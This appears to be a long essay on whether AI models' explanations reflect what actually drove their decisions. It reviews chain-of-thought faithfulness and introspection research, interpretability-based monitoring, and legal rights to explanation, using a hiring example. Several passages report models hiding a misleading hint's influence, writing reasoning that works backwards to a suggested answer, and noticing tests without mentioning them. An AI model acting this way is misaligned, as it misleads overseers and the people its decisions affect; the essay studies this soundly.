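Asking a model for its reasons does not necessarily weaken a hidden influence on its choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports how strongly an option's position affected four small models, with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning before choosing. With the instruction, the estimated effect grew in three of the models, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1. In the fourth, it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the model came to favour the opposite position.

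These experiments show that an explanation is missing something, but not what the model did instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to showing this by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the sum, while others worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

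The explanation was a good account of how people add, which the model had presumably learned from people's descriptions. Its ability to add came separately, from practice. In another case, the team gave the model a problem involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, along with an answer a user had suggested. The model worked backwards from that answer and chose an intermediate figure that would lead to it, but its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation.

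#### How much an unmentioned hint matters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to an earlier version of the review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because a hint sometimes works by changing the reasoning itself. In one example, a model given a hint took "electrical path" to mean a physical path that nothing must block, which made the hinted answer seem right. In another, the reasoning left out options, such as glaciers and grasslands, that the model would otherwise have considered. In such cases the written steps may have led to the answer, although a reader cannot tell what biased them.

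This resembles the shopper who truthfully said she chose the stockings for their softness but did not know that their position had made them seem softer. The model may likewise have rejected the applicant because it judged his two years of experience to be too little, but judged them more strictly because of the name of his home town. Its explanation would then be accurate, but he could reasonably complain that it left out the part that mattered to him.

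How often models fail to mention a hint also depends on whether one reads their reasoning or only their final answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download and collected 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had led a model to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases, because many models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning. One model did this in 94.7% of its cases and another in 19.6%. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models mentioned it in both places in 58.8% of cases. When the hint was one that Young classed as unethical, they mentioned it only in their reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

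Such percentages are rough. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time according to one automatic method and 82.6% according to another. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but neither method suggests that models always acknowledge what influenced them.

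Training and instructions can change a model's stated reasons as well as its decisions. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, trained three models on rules that rejected ordinary norms of fairness, then gave them 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a secret a user was keeping from a partner. The models' stated reasons shifted from safety to self-interest, though standing instructions at the start of the conversation could override this shift. An investigator may therefore learn something about a model's training from its explanations, even if they are a poor guide to what produced a particular decision.

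Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Evidence of some self-knowledge

A model can leave out an influence in one test and still have information about itself that nobody else has. Researchers often test for this by comparing its reports with those of another model. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. They succeeded only with fairly simple tasks, and noted that the model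 might have worked out its answer internally and then described the result.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage without special training. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. In one task, a model had to predict which word would appear at a given position in its reply, up to the tenth. In another, it had to predict, without reasoning in writing, what it would decide about a moral dilemma after it had reasoned.

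Knowing what one will do is different from knowing why. A man may be sure that he will order the fish without knowing why he prefers it. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues, addresses the question of reasons more directly. Its method is similar to that of the earlier studies Morris led on how people choose between homes and films.

Plunkett's team trained models to choose on behalf of fictional characters. The researchers gave each character random preferences by assigning a weight to each of several features. One character might care four times as much about a washing machine's noise as about its price, for example. The training data included the choices but not the weights. When the researchers then asked how much each feature counted, the models answered accurately. The models could not have guessed the answers from common sense, because the weights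 were random. Further training in reporting weights made the answers more accurate.

Lindsey tried to test whether models can detect something in their current internal state. He found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activations, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and correctly linked it to text in capital letters. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the concept at the best layer and strength, and some other models succeeded less often. He warned that even when a model detects and names the concept, the rest of its reply might be confabulated.

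A model may also have information that it does not report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied detecting anything, but the researchers found clear signs of detection inside it, which faded in the last few layers. After they gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the rate at which it reported injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected nothing. It is also worrying that a single document can change a model's reports about itself so much.

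### Other explanations of these successes

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Siyuan Song and colleagues argued that a model's correct report about itself counts as introspection only if its way of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They applied this definition to a test in which models had to guess their own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token. A model that concludes the setting was high by reading its own erratic sentence is not introspecting, because another reader could do the same.

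This is close to the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson demanded, but it also requires the outsider to have a fair chance. It also guards against a problem with comparisons between models. In a separate study of judgements about language, Song and colleagues found that models predicted themselves well largely because similar models make similar judgements.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, applied the same standard to two other kinds of test. In the first, earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some of the sentences with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. Success seemed to require information about the activations. But the sentences described good and bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her, so the model might have succeeded by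 noticing what the sentences in each group had in common.

Singh and colleagues checked this in two ways. They trained simple classifiers on the input alone, before any layer had processed it, and these did at least as well as the model. They also created new groups that did not match the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it could have reached by always naming the more common group.

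They found the same weakness in a test of conflicting beliefs, in which a prompt contradicts something the model has learned, for instance by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to sort each case into one of three groups according to how strongly its activations favoured the fact it had learned. Llama 3 was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" from the prompt was right 50% of the time.

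The injection test is harder to explain away like this, because the researcher changes the activations and leaves the text alone. Singh and colleagues thought models might detect only that something was unusual. They therefore added trials in which they altered no activations but told the model that it was obsessed with a certain subject. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, which had detected real injections with very few false alarms, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers let them answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on Claude, since only Anthropic can alter its activations. They concluded only that success in the original test does not prove that models can introspect.

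Other studies have found that models can detect an injected concept without naming it correctly. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two models reported no injections in the trials where there were none, so their reports were not random. But they often named the wrong concept, and apples was one of their most common guesses. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and found that detection depended heavily on which one the researchers injected. A person can likewise notice that she feels strange without knowing whether she is anxious or ill. She has some knowledge of her own mind, but it would not help her explain a decision.

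Singh and colleagues also required the report to come from a part of the model that represents its own states as states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes some limit would often be right, but it would not be monitoring itself in this sense. The condition is demanding enough that people may not meet it for their own judgements, if Carruthers is right that they learn about those judgements by interpreting inner speech and behaviour. Singh and colleagues accepted that this interpretive kind of introspection is easier to achieve. The rejected applicant only needs to know whether the explanation is true and whether it is connected to what caused the decision.

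### Looking inside the model

A model's explanation of its decision can be true by luck. For example, a model that always gives "inexperience" as its reason will sometimes be right. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and they look for signs of this inside a model.

Researchers repeated Plunkett's experiment with Qwen 3 models and 100 fictional characters. Early in training, the largest model already chose much as the characters should. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the weights the researchers had assigned, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The reports had become accurate although nobody had trained the model to report its weights.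 The preferences had also moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that produce words could perhaps use them.

Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every component of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of their behaviour.

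This is the best evidence so far that a model's report can share a cause with the decision it describes. But it comes from an artificial task with five features and a simple rule, and the scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method cannot yet establish whether a particular explanation is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggested that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from a process unconnected to the decision.

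Researchers can also try to read a model's activations without asking the model to explain itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model. One copy learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activations. The reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

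The team tested one description by having Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned this back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's state. About half the time, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. So the description had identified, though imperfectly, something that influenced the result.

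The same method suggested that Claude sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning it. But the method's descriptions can also be false. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the translating model might name a king who does not appear in it. It usually gets the general theme right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. An investigator who uses one of these descriptions in place of the model's own explanation therefore has to check it.

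In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text was proving easier, and tools that do this were becoming the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. The team did not yet think them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### How models compare with people

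People and models make some of the same mistakes. Both can respond to the position of an option and then explain the choice by its merits. Both give explanations that would sound reasonable to someone who knew only the general situation, as in the detergent and addition examples. In either case, a confident, detailed explanation is weak evidence of the actual reason. People defended photographs they had not chosen as fluently as those they had, and models have written equally orderly steps when a hint had given them the answer.

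People and models also seem to report an influence most accurately when it is one of a few features presented to them. In Morris and colleagues' studies of homes, people reported how much weight they gave each feature about as accurately as Atkinson and colleagues' model did later in its training. The results are not strictly comparable, because the people had their own preferences, while researchers had given the model its preferences. Earlier in training, the model reported its weights poorly, which shows that a system can choose consistently and still describe its choices badly.

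Some of what looks like confabulation may be omission. When Grassi and colleagues showed people the wrong photograph, many noticed but did not mention it. Young's models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of their answers. The people could explain why they had kept quiet, but nobody has established why the models left the hints out. One possible cause is training that rewards answers for looking well argued.

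The word "confabulation" fits people better than models, because it implies sincerity, and it is unclear whether a model can be sincere. Schwitzgebel thought that his wish to think well of himself helped keep him from noticing his anger. A model may have no such wish, and it can give an unfaithful explanation simply because training never penalised it for doing so.

A larger difference is that a language model has learned from what people write about themselves, so it may explain its behavior by applying a theory about people to a process that works quite differently, as it did with the addition. When a person explains herself by asking what would usually lead someone to act that way, she is at least applying that theory to a person. People also have other kinds of evidence, such as inner speech, bodily feelings and memories of earlier choices. Researchers do not yet know how much comparable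 evidence a model can use.

Investigators can study a model in ways they cannot study the manager. David Bau, a researcher who worked with Atkinson, said in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists may take five years to examine a handful of neurons, while computer scientists can look at billions of signals in a network within minutes. They can also change one of those signals and see whether the decision changes.

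Researchers who look inside AI models have difficulty understanding what they see. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that about 70% of the artificial neurons in a sample from GPT-2 XL, an early model, had one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. But according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that such work could guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination.

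A model's decision is easier to rerun than a person's. The company can give the model the same application a hundred times with the applicant's real home town and a hundred times with a different one. Each run starts with no memory of the others. Nobody can do this with the manager, who would remember the applicant and might guess the purpose of the test. For the same reason, the stocking experiment could not show why any one shopper chose a particular pair.

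If the model recommends rejection 90 times with the real town and 40 times with the other, the town matters to this application, even if the model's stated reason is experience. To run this test, the company must have kept the same version of the model, the full application and any standing instructions. It must also choose the replacement town carefully, since a different town might suggest a different first language or a longer journey to work. Even then, the test would show only that the town had counted against the man. Finding out whether the model had treated it as a sign of low ability or as something else would require examining the model's internal workings.

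## Whether machines should have to explain themselves more than people do

People tend to worry more about the model than about the manager because nobody can follow how the model reached its recommendation, even though the company can test it in ways that it cannot test her. Some philosophers see this as a double standard, since nobody can follow how the manager reached her decision either.

### The double-standard argument

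The best-known defence of this view comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They had in mind tools that learn their own rules from data, such as software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument before attacking it:

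1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So the demand is a mistake.

Zerilli and colleagues supported a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but objected to some regulators' demand that explanations reveal a system's internal workings. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords concluded that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could produce a full explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks for some purposes. It also wanted regulators in areas such as law, medicine and finance to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if those were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues replied that nobody asks as much of judges or doctors, and that such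 rules could keep the best tools out of the fields that most need them.

### Explaining decisions by beliefs and aims

To work out what kind of explanation people should ask for, Zerilli and colleagues borrowed an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that one can explain what something does by describing what it is made of, how its parts work together, or what it believes and wants. In their example, Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A description of billions of her neurons would be far longer, and her friends would learn less from it. A judge who explains a sentencing decision also refers to beliefs and aims, but to more of them.

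Zerilli and colleagues thought automated decisions need the same kind of explanation as human ones. A scoring tool gives some factors more weight than others, even if it doesn't believe or want anything, and people commonly explain their own decisions by saying what they gave weight to. Researchers can often estimate the tool's weights without looking inside it, by changing the information they give it and watching the result.

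Zerilli and colleagues took four styles of explanation from a study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, which used car insurance as its example. The insurer can list the factors that raised or lowered a customer's price. It can say what share of similar drivers got the cheapest rate, or describe a similar past customer. Or it can say what would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues thought the first and last styles were closest to the reasons people give. In the last style, the company might tell the rejected applicant that the model would have recommended him if he had had four years of experience.

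None of this relies on a model's own account of its reasons, which is often unfaithful. But the applicant still needs a short explanation in everyday terms to be accurate as well as useful, and Zerilli and colleagues themselves acknowledge that an explanation can be useful without being accurate.

### Whether AI is as transparent as people are

Zerilli and colleagues supported the first premise with evidence that people are often opaque. One researcher they quoted thought that human credit checkers were more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young person than for a dishevelled one. A review found that hostile publicity about a case affected judges about as much as jurors. Judges sometimes decide what outcome would be fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts rarely question a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

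This evidence shows that people's reasons are often hidden, but that is not enough to establish the premise. People who chose between homes described in a table reported quite accurately how much each feature had influenced their choice. A manager who scores written applications against a list may therefore be more transparent than a neural network doing the same job, while a manager who relies on her impression of an interview may be less transparent.

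As Doris argued, people who explain themselves to others may come to live up to their explanations, even ones that were false at first. Some philosophers call this process "mindshaping", and automated systems usually do not go through it. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who had defended a political opinion they never chose still leaned towards it a week later.

An automated explanation often has no such effect. Some companies use one program to make decisions and a second, simpler one to explain them. Suppose the first program marks people down for coming from certain towns, and people from those towns also tend to have less experience. The second program may report that inexperience was the reason. Its reports don't change how the first program decides, so the error will continue until someone notices. People who hear a reason in ordinary words may still assume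 that the system will stick to it, as they would with a person.

This difference is real, but it helps later applicants more than the man who asked. People seldom accuse one another of inconsistency. Defenders of the argument infer from this that most people live up to their stated reasons, but accusations would also be rare if nobody checked. A company can make a similar commitment on behalf of its model by announcing that experience is the criterion, testing whether the model follows it, and changing the model if it doesn't.

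So the first premise is too general. Whether the model or the manager is more transparent depends on the decision, the records the company keeps and what the applicant wants to know.

### Whether equal transparency would be enough

Hill is willing to grant the first premise but disputes the second. He thinks people can tolerate each other's hidden mental processes because those processes evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone and lead to familiar results. AI systems change quickly, learn from different data and pursue different goals. Writers such as Nick Bostrom fear that an AI system might find a strange way of carrying out its instructions and turn the universe into paper clips, which no person would decide to do. Such a system could give plausible reasons for its decisions throughout.

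Hill makes the same point about discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an AI system may discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways. An employer knows to look for prejudice about accents, names and age, but nobody would think to check whether a model marks people down for a turn of phrase that is common among applicants with a particular disability.

Hill's objection does not show that familiar prejudices are less harmful than unfamiliar ones. Employers who called back applicants with white-sounding names far more often were following a very old pattern. But investigators know to test for familiar prejudices, and they have much less to go on with a new model. This is a good reason to examine the model more closely, but a weaker reason to demand better explanations for each applicant, because a fluent account of why the model rejected one man would not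 reveal a fault that nobody had thought of.

Sometimes people also need an explanation of how a system works because it has broken down. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. To fix the fault, engineers had to know that the software was acting on a false reading from a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the planes were about to stall and "wanted" to prevent it would be accurate but incomplete, and would not help anyone fix the fault.

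A system can also work as its makers intended and still need this kind of explanation. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, which its makers treated as a measure of need. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software gave Black patients lower scores. A patient who learned only which of her details had lowered her score would not have discovered the mistake, which was the makers' decision to predict cost as a measure of need.

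Neither example strictly requires a double standard. If a driver swerves because of a seizure, people look for a medical explanation and do not ask for his reasons. If a hospital told its doctors to favour patients with large bills, it would have to justify that instruction. But such explanations are needed more often for machines, because people design and can redesign them.

#### Scale, stakes and better evidence

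Zerilli and colleagues considered several other grounds for a higher standard, including that a single algorithm can make decisions about millions of people. They replied that some people, such as supreme court judges, have just as much influence, and that standards should depend on what is at stake, whoever or whatever decides. For high-stakes decisions such as parole, they recommended certification and regular independent reviews of performance, whereas certification alone might be enough for a program that recommends films.

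This reply supports a higher standard for many hiring models in practice, because the stakes are higher by Zerilli and colleagues' own test. The manager may interview fifty people in a year. If hundreds of companies buy the same model, it may screen applications from a million, and the same hidden fault could keep one man out of every job he applies for.

Another ground is that people work in groups, whose members can challenge one another's reasons. Zerilli and colleagues doubted that this always helps. They cited a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people waiting to use a photocopier were more willing to let someone push in if she gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies". The experiment involved only a small favour, so it is weak evidence about hiring panels. But it suggests that people can be satisfied with an explanation that explains nothing,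 which is also a danger with fluent language models.

They also allowed one exception. If AI could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, the law might rightly hold it to that higher standard. They did not extend the exception to transparency, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. It is no longer safe to assume that they can't be, because investigators can rerun a model, change one detail at a time and look at its internal signals. If AI should meet a higher standard wherever it can do much better than people, companies should have to run those tests.

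### Consideration as well as disclosure

The debate so far has been about what the company should tell the applicant. In 2023 the philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argued that decision-makers also owe people a duty of consideration, and that using an opaque system can sometimes violate it. The duty concerns what decision-makers believe about a person and how they use those beliefs in deciding.

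If the model rejects the man and nobody at the company knows which facts about him it relied on, nobody there can judge whether those facts were relevant to the job. On this view, the company may have wronged him even if the model is usually right and even if he never asks for an explanation. Sending him one afterwards would not put this right unless someone had first checked that the model's grounds were good.

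The duty applies to people as well. A manager who rejects an applicant on a hunch, without knowing what prompted it, has not given him proper consideration either. But she could have reread his application against a list of criteria. The company would need to test its model before it could do anything comparable, and an employer that buys the model from another firm may not have the access needed to test it.

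### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

People find machines more troubling than other people, even if the two are often equally hard to understand. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) traced this partly to an illusion. Earlier research had found that people think they know how everyday devices work until they have to explain them, and the paper applied the same method to decisions.

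They ran three experiments online, each with about 400 people. Participants read about a judge who assesses whether a prisoner will reoffend, a recruiter who reviews video interviews, or a radiologist who looks for arthritis on a scan. Others read about an algorithm that does the same job. Half of each group rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The rest had to explain the process in detail before they rated it. The average ratings were:

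| Decision | Person, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the process lowered the ratings for both people and algorithms, but more for people. Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that participants had imagined how they would make the decision themselves and assumed that the judge or recruiter did the same.

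They tested this in two ways. In one experiment, they told some of 400 participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told the others that it is very difficult. In the first group, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm after participants tried to explain the process. In the second group, they fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, but the difference between those two falls could have been due to chance. How well participants thought they understood their own way of judging also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with their ratings for the algorithm (0.48).

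In the other experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist. This reduced the drop in their ratings for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm had no reliable effect.

The results show that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions, but Bonezzi and colleagues did not measure their actual understanding. Even after trying to explain the process, participants rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. They may have been partly right, since most adults have been to a job interview. Participants also had no information about how the particular judge or algorithm worked, and a good explanation might have changed their ratings.

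A further experiment found that the illusion makes people trust human decisions more. It might sometimes make them trust human decisions less. For example, someone who would favour applicants of her own sex may expect a recruiter to do so too, and therefore prefer the algorithm.

The feeling that the manager is easier to understand is therefore weak evidence that she is. This helps Zerilli and colleagues against critics who rely on that feeling, but not against Hill, who was willing to accept that people are just as opaque.

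### When the law makes people give reasons

American law has several standards for when people must explain their decisions, so there is no single human standard to compare machines with. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a survey by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, describes several of them. A judge who sentences someone for a crime has to explain the sentence, but can often decide whether to grant a hearing with little or no explanation. Nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. A government agency must explain a new policy in public, but courts usually accept its later decisions in particular cases unless they are arbitrary. Employers generally don't have to explain why they rejected an applicant until the applicant produces some evidence of discrimination.

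Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought that people are generally obliged to explain a decision when it affects someone else, it would be useful to know whether it was a mistake, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. The rejected applicant's case meets the first two conditions, but he may know too little to meet the third. He heard the manager's questions and saw her face, which could have given him grounds for suspicion, but a model gives him nothing of that kind. This is a reason to explain an automated decision to him without first requiring evidence of a mistake.

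Some reasons for excusing people from explanations do not apply to machines. The law does not require jurors to explain their verdicts, partly because they might then choose a popular verdict over a correct one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues pointed out that this pressure does not affect AI systems. Explaining every diagnosis to a colleague also takes a doctor's time away from other patients, which is not a problem for a model, although building and testing an explanation system costs money.

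They found more agreement about what an explanation should contain. It should answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the outcome?
- Why did two similar cases turn out differently, or two different cases turn out the same?

An investigator can answer all three questions for an AI system by varying its inputs. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore recommended holding AI to a similar standard to people for now, so that companies could not escape scrutiny by handing decisions to software. They left open whether the standards should later differ.

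They also noted two practical differences. A person can usually be asked for reasons afterwards, but a company has to decide in advance to store what its system did. And a company that wants to know whether its model uses age or race as a factor needs data on people's age or race, which it might prefer not to collect. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made this easier by allowing companies that develop or use AI systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

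Part of the 2017 comparison is now out of date. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expected AI systems to struggle with questions their makers had not planned for. A language model will answer almost any question about its decision, but the answer may be false.

American courts have not always insisted on access to an algorithm. A Wisconsin judge considered a risk score from a commercial program before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years. Loomis objected that he could not find out how the program had classed him as high-risk, because its owner kept the method secret. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016, partly because the score was not the only basis for the sentence. Some legislatures have required more disclosure. A 2020 Illinois law, which Bonezzi and colleagues cite, requires employers that use AI to assess video interviews to tell applicants how it evaluates them.

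### Rights to an explanation in Europe

European law gives people rights over automated decisions that they do not have over human ones. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, companies generally may not make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects by automated means alone. There are exceptions, for example where the person has consented, but the company must then provide safeguards. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". As Zerilli and colleagues noted, the Regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had a right to such an explanation.

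On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that the customer could not be relied on to pay. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. The credit firm might be able to comply by saying how far different data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. If the firm believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

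This is close to what Zerilli and colleagues proposed. The customer gets an explanation an ordinary person can use, and a specialist sees the internal workings if anyone needs to. But the explanation has to describe what the firm actually did, so a plausible but wrong reason from a second program would not satisfy the Court.

These rights apply only to automated decisions. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore cannot safely avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. But if the employee weighs the recommendation against other evidence, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

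The EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed cases. Its *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people ask the organisation that made a decision to explain what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the final decision based on the system's output.

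It is unclear whether job applicants can use this right yet. The July 2026 amendment left Article 86's start date at 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For recruitment systems, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An applicant who asked for an explanation today could point to the original date, and the company could reply that its model is not yet legally a high-risk system. The company's reply seems stronger, but a court may have to decide.

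Even after December 2027, some applicants will probably have no such right. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer that keeps using an old system could therefore stay outside these rules, although the GDPR would still apply to fully automated decisions.

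None of these rights would help the man if the manager had rejected him without using any software. He could ask for the personal data the company held about him, which might include her interview notes, and he could bring a discrimination claim. But the company would not have to explain her decision merely because it affected him badly. So European law does have a double standard. Hill's argument supports it to some extent, and so does how little applicants can see of an automated decision. These are reasons to require more of companies that use AI, but they do not show that a manager should have to explain so little.

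### The same rejection by a manager and by a model

Suppose the man asks the company the three questions that Doshi-Velez and colleagues listed. If the manager rejected him, she can say what she thinks the main factors were, and the company can check her answer against her notes, her criteria and her earlier decisions.

The manager cannot reliably say whether she would have hired the man if his accent had been different. The company could ask a colleague to score a written transcript of the interview with his name removed. If the colleague rated his answers highly, the manager would have to explain why she rejected him. If the colleague rated them poorly, the rejection would look defensible, though the accent might still have caused it.

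If the model rejected him, the company can answer the same question much more directly. Suppose the model scores each application out of 100 and recommends anyone who gets 70 or more. The man got 64. He would have got 73 with four years of experience instead of two, or 72 with only his home town changed.

The company could now truthfully tell him that he would have succeeded with two more years of experience, without telling him anything about the town. Explanations of what would have to change have this weakness because there are often several such changes, and the company can choose which one to mention. The Court of Justice's ruling does not clearly prevent this. The man would be better protected if he could ask the company to test particular factors, or if a regulator could test a standard list that included home town, age and sex.

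The company should also have to show how the model treats applicants as a group, since a single case would not reveal the kind of unfamiliar fault that worries Hill. It could compare the scores of people from different towns who have similar work histories, and check whether the high scorers it hired did the job well. It would be unreasonable to require all this of a manager who hires two people a year, but a company whose managers make thousands of decisions could reasonably be required to compare their results in the same way.

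In many companies, the manager would see the model's recommendation and then decide for herself. The man might want to know how much it had influenced her. People often fail to notice this kind of influence, so she may sincerely say that she made up her own mind even if the model swayed her. The company could find out more by having her record her own assessment before she sees the model's score. If she had decided to interview him and changed her mind a minute after seeing his score of 64, her explanation would have to include the model.

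## Whether an AI system can itself be held responsible

Suppose the company's tests show that the man was turned down for the job because of his home town. He could blame the people who built or bought the model, but could he sensibly blame the model itself? The model's account of its own reasons is unreliable, but so are people's accounts of theirs, and we still hold people responsible. So if a machine cannot be responsible, it must be because it lacks something that people have.

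Most writers on AI ethics think that machines cannot be moral agents, although they disagree about why. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, call this view "an article of faith" in the field. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for its conduct. Moral agency differs from moral status, which concerns whether others can wrong the system, and from skill at handling moral questions, which a system might have without being responsible for anything.

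### Vulnerability to blame

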